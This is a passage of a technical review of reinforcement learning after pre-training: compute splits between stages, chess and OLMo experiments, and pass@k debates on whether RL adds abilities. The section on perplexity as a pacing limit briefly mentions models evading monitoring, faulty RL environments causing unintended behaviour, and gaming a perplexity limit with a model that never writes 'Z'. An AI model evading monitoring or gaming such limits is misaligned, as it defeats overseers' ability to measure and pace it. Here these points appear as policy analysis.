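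RL tended to become more useful when they increased the amount of mathematical text instead. They started from a model pre-trained on 160 billion tokens and gave it different amounts of mid-training. Without mid-training, RL sometimes gave worse results than SFT alone. With more mathematical text, RL's advantage over SFT tended to grow, and scores levelled off at around 32 billion tokens. Bansal and colleagues similarly found that 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text made RL much more effective on MATH.

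Qi and colleagues also found that RL adds less after heavy SFT, whether the model trains on the same examples many times or on many more examples. Comparing checkpoints can therefore understate how much pre-training affects RL if SFT has already made most of the improvement.

### Evidence from larger models

Much of the evidence on model size comes from outside the chess study. Tan and colleagues ran RL on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the error rate fell roughly as a power of RL compute. Larger models improved faster, but the advantage of extra size shrank above 32 billion parameters. A formula fitted to the models up to 32 billion parameters predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would improve. A formula of the same form also fit Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. These results agree with the small positive effect of model size in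 chess, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of pre-training tokens.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested the straight-line approximation on a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both the line and the S-curve to the first 200 updates of two runs, then continued the runs to 350 updates. The two fits were almost identical over the first 200 updates. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the run trained on mathematics and code began to flatten, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores. A straight line is therefore adequate within the range of the fitted data but unreliable beyond it.

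*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how the number of pre-training tokens affects RL gains in a larger model. Mao, Yu and colleagues took checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and, without SFT in between, ran 500 RL updates on each with computer-generated arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points. At 462 billion tokens, the best accuracy after RL was 8.5%. At 3,896 billion, RL raised accuracy from 2.5% to an average of 82%.

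Accuracy before RL was a poor predictor of this. Two checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but in their best runs the earlier one reached 8.5% and the later one reached 55%. Pre-training had evidently improved the later checkpoint in ways that its accuracy before RL didn't reflect.

The gain in this experiment grew much more abruptly than it would have if it were linear in log₁₀ T. As with the synthetic school problems, many of these similar questions may have become learnable together. The timing also varied by task. On questions that required combining invented facts, RL already reached 97.5% at 462 billion tokens.

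In *EvoLM*, Qi and colleagues place the slowdown at roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, but Mao and colleagues found that most of OLMo-2 7B's improvement on arithmetic came between about 65 and 550. So the point at which more pre-training stops improving RL seems to depend on the task and the data as well as on the ratio of tokens to parameters.

None of these experiments measures how the slope changes with pre-training tokens in a model much larger than 1 billion parameters. The chess study also covers large models only with relatively little training. Its highest pre-training budget allowed about 16 billion tokens for the 680-million-parameter model, or 24 per parameter, whereas developers now use hundreds or thousands per parameter. At those ratios, extra tokens lower the loss much less, and we don't know whether they still make RL faster.

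## How should computing power be divided between pre-training and reinforcement learning?

More pre-training makes RL work better, but with a fixed budget it leaves less compute for sampling answers during RL. The best split is the one where the last unit of compute adds as much to performance in one stage as in the other. If it added more in one stage, moving some compute there from the other would raise the final score.

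### The best split as a formula

Let R be the score after both stages, C_pt the compute for pre-training and C_RL the compute for RL. The condition is then

∂R/∂C_pt = ∂R/∂C_RL

In the joint law from the chess study, every tenfold increase in RL compute adds g points, so one more FLOP of RL adds g/(C_RL × ln 10). Let s be the number of points that a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would add if RL compute stayed the same. One more FLOP of pre-training then adds s/(C_pt × ln 10). Setting the two equal gives C_RL/C_pt = g/s, so

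best RL share = g/(g + s)

Suppose that ten times as much RL adds 6 points and ten times as much pre-training adds 18. The best RL share is 6/24, or 25%. Other splits of the same budget lose this much:

| RL share | Points lost compared with the best split |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 12.4 |

A developer can be 15 percentage points off the best split of computing power between pre-training and reinforcement learning and lose almost no performance, but giving either stage almost no computing power makes performance much worse.

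The formula also explains why a weak starting model needs more pre-training. If the model almost never answers correctly, g is close to zero, and so is the best RL share. With more pre-training, g rises, and s eventually falls as the loss levels off. Both changes raise the best RL share.

In practice, g and s change with the split, so finding the best share requires a search. The straight line is also unreliable for very short RL runs, where it can predict a score below the model's score before RL. The chess team therefore used the score after SFT as the minimum for any prediction.

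### The best split in the chess study

Before using the law, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured the best split directly. For each model size and total budget, the team trained each available checkpoint with RL, using the rest of the budget, and recorded which combination scored highest. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. At low budgets, the extra RL compute from starting RL earlier didn't make up for the weaker checkpoint.

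The team used the law to compare splits that nobody had run. They considered 13 model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters and 260 total budgets, with about 400 ways of dividing each budget. For each size, they took the smallest budget at which that size was the best choice. The best RL share was about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and about 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. By the formula above, a tenfold increase in pre-training helped the smaller model 4 times as much as a tenfold increase in RL, and the larger model 2.6 times as much.

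The measured share rises faster, probably because it comes from a single small model. A network with 20 million parameters benefits less and less from extra text, so RL soon becomes the better use of compute. If the developer can also make the network bigger, pre-training stays worthwhile for longer.

With RL planned, the best number of pre-training tokens stayed close to the optimum for pre-training alone, so there was no reason to change the model's size or train it for longer. For chess, though, that optimum is more than the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter at the budgets the team studied.

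The exact best shares are uncertain because scores change little near the optimum, as in the example. A wide range of shares came within half a percentage point of the best predicted score. That whole range of shares rose as compute increased, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

We can't infer the right RL share for a frontier model from this trend. By the chess study's rule for the best model size, going from 50 to 680 million parameters takes about 60 times as much pre-training compute, so the RL share rises by 4 or 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in that compute. Estimating the share for a model trained with 10^26 FLOPs would mean extending the trend to about a million times the compute of the largest chess runs.

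All these shares are for pass@1. For pass@16, RL helped the 20-million-parameter model, mostly early in training, but left the larger models' scores nearly flat or slightly lower. Using the same compute for more pre-training often gave a higher pass@16. The formula gives an RL share close to zero when g is close to zero for the chosen measure. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them should therefore use less compute for RL than one who needs the first answer to be right.

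### Time, text and skills

The chess study measures computing power in FLOPs, but developers pay for processor time. Each rollout token takes about 10 FLOPs per parameter (2 to write it, 2 for the reference model to score it and 6 for the update), compared with 6 for a pre-training token. Rollouts are also slow to generate because the model must write each token before starting the next, whereas in pre-training it processes all the tokens of a text at once.

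The chess team reports that 2,000 RL updates on the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours of processor time on H200s. Even if every answer had the maximum length, the updates would have required only about 6 × 10^18 FLOPs. That averages about 10^13 FLOPs per second, on a processor capable of nearly 10^15. Very small models use such processors inefficiently in any case, so the gap should be narrower for large models.

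The best share of processor time for RL can stay the same even when rollouts are slow. If RL takes three times as long per FLOP, its curve against the logarithm of time shifts sideways but keeps the same slope. With g = 6 and s = 18, the best RL share is still 25% of processor time, but that time provides only 10% of the FLOPs. Two developers could therefore follow the same policy and report very different RL shares if one counts processor time and the other counts FLOPs.

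A shortage of good text can raise the best share for RL. Once a developer has used the best text, more pre-training means repeating it or adding worse text, so s falls. If s fell from 18 points to 6 in the example, the best RL share would rise to 50%. RL can run short of data too, since a model can overfit a small set of questions, but in some subjects programs can generate new questions with checkable answers.

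Some skills hardly appear in text, such as working for hours with a particular set of software tools. Suppose the developer also values such a skill, and that ten times as much RL adds 30 points to it while more pre-training adds nothing. If both skills count equally, the RL side of the formula becomes 6 + 30 and the best share rises from 25% to 67%. RL could then take most of the compute even though pre-training is the better way to improve the skills that both stages can teach. The model would still need enough pre-training to succeed at the new skill occasionally.

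### Choosing the size of the model

A larger model learns more from each token but takes more compute to sample from. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on fixed RL compute budgets. The larger models got fewer rollouts and updates for the same FLOPs, so the best settings for one size didn't carry over to another.

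The best split of compute also depended on the type of reward. With rewards from a fixed program, the 3-billion-parameter model earned the highest training reward when about 72% of the compute went to updates. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning steps, the best figure was about 44%, partly because the judge used some of the budget. However, accuracy on the first attempt was often highest with many updates, whatever the type of reward. The experiments were small, with two answers per question and only a small set of added parameters trained, so these percentages are unlikely to hold elsewhere.

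The best evidence on model size for RL without pre-training comes from games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. They measured an agent's size by the FLOPs it uses per frame. The best size grew roughly as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax, where C is total compute. With ten times the compute, the best agent is therefore about 2.7 times as large and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames. This is close to the Chinchilla rule, in which model size and training data grow equally.

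The team fitted these laws on budgets up to 10^17 FLOPs and tested them at 10^18. The predicted size was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but agents of the predicted sizes performed almost as well as the best ones. A final Craftax agent, trained with 10^19 FLOPs, scored 54.0%, while the previous record was 20.6%.

The best agent size didn't always grow with the budget, though. At one point in Craftax, tripling the budget made a smaller agent better than a larger one, and the order reversed at a higher budget. During that stretch the agents learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies, which had earlier earned them rewards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents reused the capacity they had needed for fighting, so a larger network had no advantage and the smaller one could train on more frames. They doubt that one scaling law can describe every RL task.

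These results suggest that choosing a small model to save compute on rollouts becomes less worthwhile as the RL budget grows. A language model's size is fixed before RL starts, so the developer has to pick one size that suits both pre-training and RL. The results can't determine how to divide compute between the two stages, because the agents had no pre-training.

### Ord's estimate of how RL scales

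In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much RL it takes to match the gains from other uses of compute. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, rose from about 33% to 66% on AIME with 100 times as much RL compute. Letting it reason for longer, with 100 times as much compute per answer, raised its score from about 20% to 80%. RL needed about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. A later chart for o1 and its successor, o3, fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

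To include pre-training, Ord used two earlier estimates that 100 times as much training has about the same effect as 1,000 times as much compute per answer. Together with the previous steps, this implies that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take about a millionfold increase in RL.

Two tenfold increases in pre-training match six in RL, so s = 3g and the equal-return condition gives a best RL share of 25%. RL can therefore scale much worse than pre-training and still deserve a substantial part of the budget. The 25% figure falls within the chess study's range of 20% to 28%, but this is probably a coincidence, since the models, tasks and methods have little in common.

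By the same numbers, adding RL compute was at first much more effective than adding pre-training compute. When RL makes up 1% of training compute, an extra FLOP of RL adds 33 times as much as an extra FLOP of pre-training. At 50%, it adds only a third as much. Ord makes a similar point about total training compute. If RL compute is 1% of pre-training compute, ten times as much RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would soon be unable to scale up RL without a large increase in total compute, perhaps after one more tenfold increase in RL.

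The comparison with pre-training is the weakest step in this estimate. Andy Jones's estimate, one of the two earlier ones, comes from board-game agents that learned by playing against themselves and had no pre-training on text. The slopes for RL also reflect the methods and questions OpenAI was using at the time. While RL runs were small, adding compute was cheaper than writing better questions. Larger runs give developers more reason to pay for better questions, which could make the slope steeper. If matching one tenfold increase in pre-training took two tenfold increases in RL instead of three, the best RL share would be 33%. If it took 1.5, the best share would be 40%.

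Another objection is that RL and longer reasoning aren't interchangeable, since the performance of a base model that reasons for 100 times as long may level off well below that of a model trained with RL. Ord accepts that RL makes longer reasoning useful, by a factor of about 30 in one early example, and suggests that this may be RL's most important contribution. But longer reasoning takes extra computing power every time someone uses the model, whereas training takes it only once. Ord's estimate is therefore best read as a warning that further progress may require more computing power each time a model is used, not as evidence that RL has stopped being worthwhile.

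### What laboratories have disclosed

Ord described AI companies in 2025 as reticent about how much compute they spend on RL, and noted that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts. The available figures range from less than 1% of pre-training compute to about the same amount:

| Model | RL compute compared with pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | About 0.6% or less | Calculated from published token and rollout counts |
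| o1 and o3 (2024 and 2025) | Perhaps 1% and 10% | Ord's illustration; OpenAI's chart shows only the tenfold increase |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About equal | A chart in xAI's launch video |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic gave only an upper limit on training compute |

If R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts averaged no more than 10,000 tokens, then at 10 FLOPs per parameter per token they would have taken at most about 0.6% of the compute used to pre-train the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Their share of processor time would be higher.

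According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOPs each, and many used far less. That limits how much RL they could have had but doesn't show how their compute was divided between pre-training and RL.

If Ord's slopes were right, Grok 4's equal split would give more compute to RL than is best for general reasoning. xAI may have had good reasons for the split, such as skills that only RL could teach. It may also have counted compute differently, since the chart's units are unclear.

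### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

The division of compute became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pre-training loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

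In the joint law, a perplexity limit restricts f(L), the part of the score that depends on pre-training loss, and leaves RL compute unrestricted. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this problem on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on RL.

*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's overall capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. RL training itself doesn't account for all of these differences, because o1 and o3 also reason for longer before they answer.

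Kaplan also argues that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more RL. Once a developer reaches the limit, it can no longer use extra compute to lower the loss, so it puts that compute into RL even if the gain is small. Kaplan considers this riskier because RL may be more likely to make a model behave in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are sets of tasks with their own rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

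Developers could also get around a limit by making the measured loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains one. They think auditors would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones.

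Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pre-training. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support the limit as part of a wider agreement.

How much a perplexity limit would slow progress depends on how far RL and other methods can improve a model without a better base. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good bases, capability scores rose about half as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) as the best scores overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to those models, and it comes from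 a period when developers were free to improve both stages. Under a limit, they would move people and compute from pre-training to RL, so progress could be faster than the estimate suggests.

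## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or make existing ones more likely?

How far RL can take a model without a better base depends on whether it can add abilities, or only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. People who doubt that RL adds anything new may be making any of three claims:

- RL can't produce an answer to which the base model gives zero probability.
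- RL can't solve a question that the base model fails in k attempts, where k is some large number.
- RL can't teach a new skill, meaning a procedure that also works on questions outside the training set.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that the claim about zero probability rules out almost nothing, because a language model gives every text some probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, although this would take more computing power than anyone has.

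Whether the claim about k attempts is true depends on k. A base model with a 0.1% pass rate on a question has a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, 64% in 1,024 and more than 99.9% in 8,192. The same RL run can therefore seem to add an ability at k = 128 but not at k = 8,192.

A model can also gain a useful ability by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It then finds the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 97%, the model solves the problem in 54% of attempts. No practical amount of sampling from the base model would have produced the solution. People can disagree about whether to call this a new ability, but an experiment can test whether the improvement carries over to new problems.

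### Base models catch up over many attempts

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for sharpening in April 2025. They tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after RL. For mathematics, they compared the base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1-8B with versions that another team had trained using GRPO without SFT. They sampled 128 to 1,024 answers per question.

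The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Results were similar on the programming and image problems, although the starting models for these had already been instruction-tuned.

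The RL-trained models also solved few questions that their base models had not. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. After RL it solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, RL training led to one newly solved problem, while four that the base model had solved were no longer solved.

Yue and colleagues then ran GRPO themselves on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 training problems from a collection of competition mathematics and 821 test problems from the same collection:

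| GRPO updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on the test problems came in the first 150 updates, when coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. With 128 questions per update, the model had by then practised each training problem about 29 times, so part of the drop in pass@256 may be due to overfitting. But pass@256 also fell on the training problems, which overfitting doesn't explain and interference between questions could.

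The loss of coverage also depends on the training settings. Models trained with three of the six RL algorithms that the team compared had a slightly higher pass@256 on the test problems than the base model. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 also improved coverage, but the base model still overtook the RL-trained one at large k.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that every line of reasoning in the RL-trained model was already present in the base model. Their evidence is that the RL-trained model's answers have low perplexity under the base model, which means that the base model gives their tokens high probability on average. But they tested this on only two problems, and an answer can have low perplexity even if it contains a step that the base model would almost never take. In a 1,000-token answer, one decisive step with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by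 only about 1.4%.

### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues looked at individual questions with much larger values of k. They gave each model 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 per question in other subjects, except OLMo-2, which got 256. They counted a question as gained if only the RL-trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

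| Model after RL | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these gains and losses are luck, since a question with a very low pass rate can be solved in one set of attempts and not in another. Between two identical models, luck would produce about as many gains as losses. Chance could easily explain the differences for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo-2, but not a gain of 48 questions against a loss of 175.

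The starting models had already solved nearly every question on several of the mathematics benchmarks. This left little room for gains, so a model that stopped solving even a few of those questions was likely to have a net loss. ProRL's gains were larger outside mathematics, where 3.6% of the questions it solved were ones the starting model had not solved, compared with 0.7% in mathematics.

Most of these starting models were fine-tuned models rather than base models. ProRL, Skywork and AceReason all began with models trained with SFT to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so the counts measure what RL adds to a model that already reasons at length.

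Wu and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same collection of problems. On Minerva, pass@1 was 40.8% with the RL algorithm DAPO and 36.0% with SFT. At 256 attempts, SFT scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. DAPO reduced the number of questions solved at least once on four of six benchmarks, while SFT reduced it on none. But SFT trained on written solutions, which provided information that RL had to find by sampling.

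Token-level randomness is a poor guide to coverage. ProRL's token choices were more random after RL, but its final answers to a given question varied much less. A developer who monitors only token-level randomness could miss this drop in the variety of answers.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A high pass@k can come partly from lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct.

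They applied this stricter pass@k to Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with DAPO, both of which Yue and colleagues had also tested. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times. The base model again caught up when only final answers were checked, but when the reasoning was checked too, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, whose problems were published too late to be in the base model's pre-training data.

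On the other benchmarks, checking the reasoning made less difference. Both models soon found valid solutions to most problems in MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another school competition. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues think this is because DAPO's training data contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The judge can be wrong too, and its errors matter more when k is large. If it accepted 1% of faulty solutions, a question with 100 faulty solutions that reach the right answer would have a 63% chance of counting as solved. Wen and colleagues tried three rules for accepting a solution, and the RL-trained model's scores stayed high even under the strictest, which required every judgement of a solution to be positive.

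To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read some solutions by hand. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could guess, then looked at those it solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for five of six such problems, not counting a seventh that was ambiguous, and the RL-trained model had done so for four of six. So base models do sometimes solve hard problems properly, but six problems are too few to establish how often. Lucky guesses also can't explain the programming results, because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test.

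Wen and colleagues explain why rewarding only the final answer can also improve the reasoning. For example, if 20% of a model's solutions use valid reasoning, and valid reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time, the overall pass rate is 26%. With a large group of sampled solutions, GRPO then gives valid solutions an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty ones −0.36, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is valid. A faulty solution that reaches the right answer still gets +1.69. In the team's training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still used faulty reasoning.

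The base model could still have had a small chance of producing each valid solution, but the checked results show that it would often need more than 1,024 attempts to produce one.

### Does longer training help?

RL runs may also have been too short and too narrow to find anything new. Mingjie Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2025 and tested it with ProRL, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of subjects for thousands of updates. They occasionally reset the reference model in the KL penalty so that the penalty didn't hold the model close to its starting point. *BroRL* later took the second version of this model, which had been trained for 3,000 updates, and trained it further with larger groups.

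One of the subjects was Reasoning Gym, the collection of computer-generated puzzles, which Wu and colleagues left out of their counts and tested separately. The results varied by puzzle:

- On a hard version of graph colouring, ProRL raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every puzzle.
- On three other kinds of puzzle, including a graph-colouring task with 20 points, the first version of ProRL kept a lead at the largest number of attempts tested.
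- On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised pass@1 from 4% to 28%. With 1,024 attempts, however, the starting model solved 40% of the puzzles and ProRL only 30%.

Wu and colleagues accepted more answer formats than the standard checker does because the starting model often gave correct answers in the wrong format. With the standard checker, some of the gains from learning the right format during RL would have looked like better reasoning.

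*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary (2025)* proposes that RL first concentrates on answers the model is already likely to give, which can narrow coverage, and starts to explore and widen coverage only after long training. ProRL's gains on unfamiliar puzzles fit this account, but its results elsewhere don't. The first version gained 36 questions and lost 163, while the second, with more training, gained 48 and lost 175. Wu and colleagues also tracked a 300-update DAPO run on the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model. On olympiad problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, coverage rose at some intermediate checkpoints and then ended below where it began, the opposite of the proposed order. More training alone doesn't seem to widen coverage.

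### From no successes to almost all

Clearer evidence of a new skill comes from a task the model is very unlikely to have seen before. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, an old online game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories and new families of puzzles. In one family, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. The prompt included the rules of the language, and the model had to work out how to use them.

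Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Given these 12,800 failures, its average pass rate was probably below 0.023%. Training with ordinary GRPO did not improve the model, as expected when every answer in a group is wrong.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The reward rose for about 100 updates and levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. They took a checkpoint from this stage and switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose sharply, and by the end the model solved all the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this sudden success after a long period of apparent stagnation "grokking".

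The jump could come from slow amplification of rare successes rather than a discovery made at that moment. Each update used 48 questions with 16 answers each, so the model produced about 350,000 answers over the 450 updates. Even at a pass rate of 0.01%, about 35 of them would have been correct. In the one-parameter model from earlier, the pass rate also stays close to zero for a long time while the parameter moves steadily, and then climbs quickly.

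By any practical definition, though, the model learned a new skill, because it went from no successes to reliably solving puzzles that were not in its training set. Partial credit was essential because it rewarded progress before the model had written a single complete program. It wasn't enough on a harder family of puzzles, where the partial reward rose a little but the model never solved one.

To test how far such skills carry over, the team trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training problem covered one of six features, such as gravity or a rotating container. After 300 updates, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems for several pairs of features it had never practised together, up from almost none. On harder versions of the training problems, its success rate fell with difficulty, from between 50% and 75% on the easiest to single digits on the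 hardest. The rate remained near zero on problems that needed a different approach, such as recognising starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

### Combining skills the model already has

RL might add abilities mainly by teaching a model to combine things it can already do. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with functions that change a string of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, g(f(cat)) is "ttaacc". The model learned the individual functions before RL, so the team knew exactly which skills it had.

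When Yuan and colleagues used RL on combinations of two functions, the model learned to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including combinations of more than two. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects. RL on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them.

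Most experiments on other tasks also suggest that models need practice at combining skills, not just at each skill separately. *OMEGA (2025)* used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but rarely solved problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training (2026)* found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills didn't reliably help with combined tasks. The bouncing-ball result is an exception. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a program can join two pieces of simulation code without new reasoning, whereas combining two mathematical techniques usually requires it.

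*Composition-RL (2026)* applied the idea to ordinary problems by linking two so that the second needs the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did much better on chains of three:

| Parameters | RL on single problems | RL on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Some of this gain may come from getting used to long, linked questions. Another explanation in the paper is that the final reward also depends on an intermediate step, because a model can hardly answer the second problem correctly without solving the first.

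How much RL can do here depends on the training before it. *Select and Improve (2026)* used chains of short algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When SFT included chains of two problems, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. When SFT included no chains, RL did not help, even though the model could solve the individual problems. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' results. A difference in starting pass rates might explain the conflict, because RL can reinforce only the combinations that a model sometimes produces by chance, as with Qu's small models in *Primitives and Paths*.

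The structure of a problem also affects what the model learns first. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. RL-trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and found forms of expression that were new to them. They learned expressions with two balanced halves before long chains of operations. This pattern would be hard to explain if RL only made memorised solutions more likely.

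### Raising rare moves and reinforcing wrong ones

Language models' answers are usually too long for researchers to trace how RL changes each choice. But in chess, they can calculate the probability that a model assigns to every legal move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* calculated these probabilities for its chess models before and after RL, averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning in each position.

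The simplest way for RL to make already likely moves more likely would be to raise every move's probability to the same power and rescale. If three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, squaring and rescaling gives 78%, 20% and 2%. This can't change the order of the moves, so a correct move that starts third stays third. RL did concentrate probability in this way on average, but the formula fitted only moderately well, and the amount of concentration varied widely between positions.

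The team then sorted the changes into types. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from below 5% into the top three, which raising every move's probability to the same power could never do. But on harder puzzles it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that was already ranked first, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Gains on some puzzles and losses on others could explain why RL improved pass@1 much more consistently than pass@16.

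A model that gives a move a probability of just under 5% can already make that move, and has about a 56% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. So for a single move, this result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues. But puzzles often need several correct moves in a row. If a puzzle needs three and each has a probability of 4%, the model finds the whole solution about once in 16,000 attempts. Raising each probability to 60% increases that to more than one in five.

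In these runs, RL also changed how the models searched. They considered more and better candidate moves, but they looked no further ahead than before and still struggled to find sequences of more than five moves.

### Why the starting point matters

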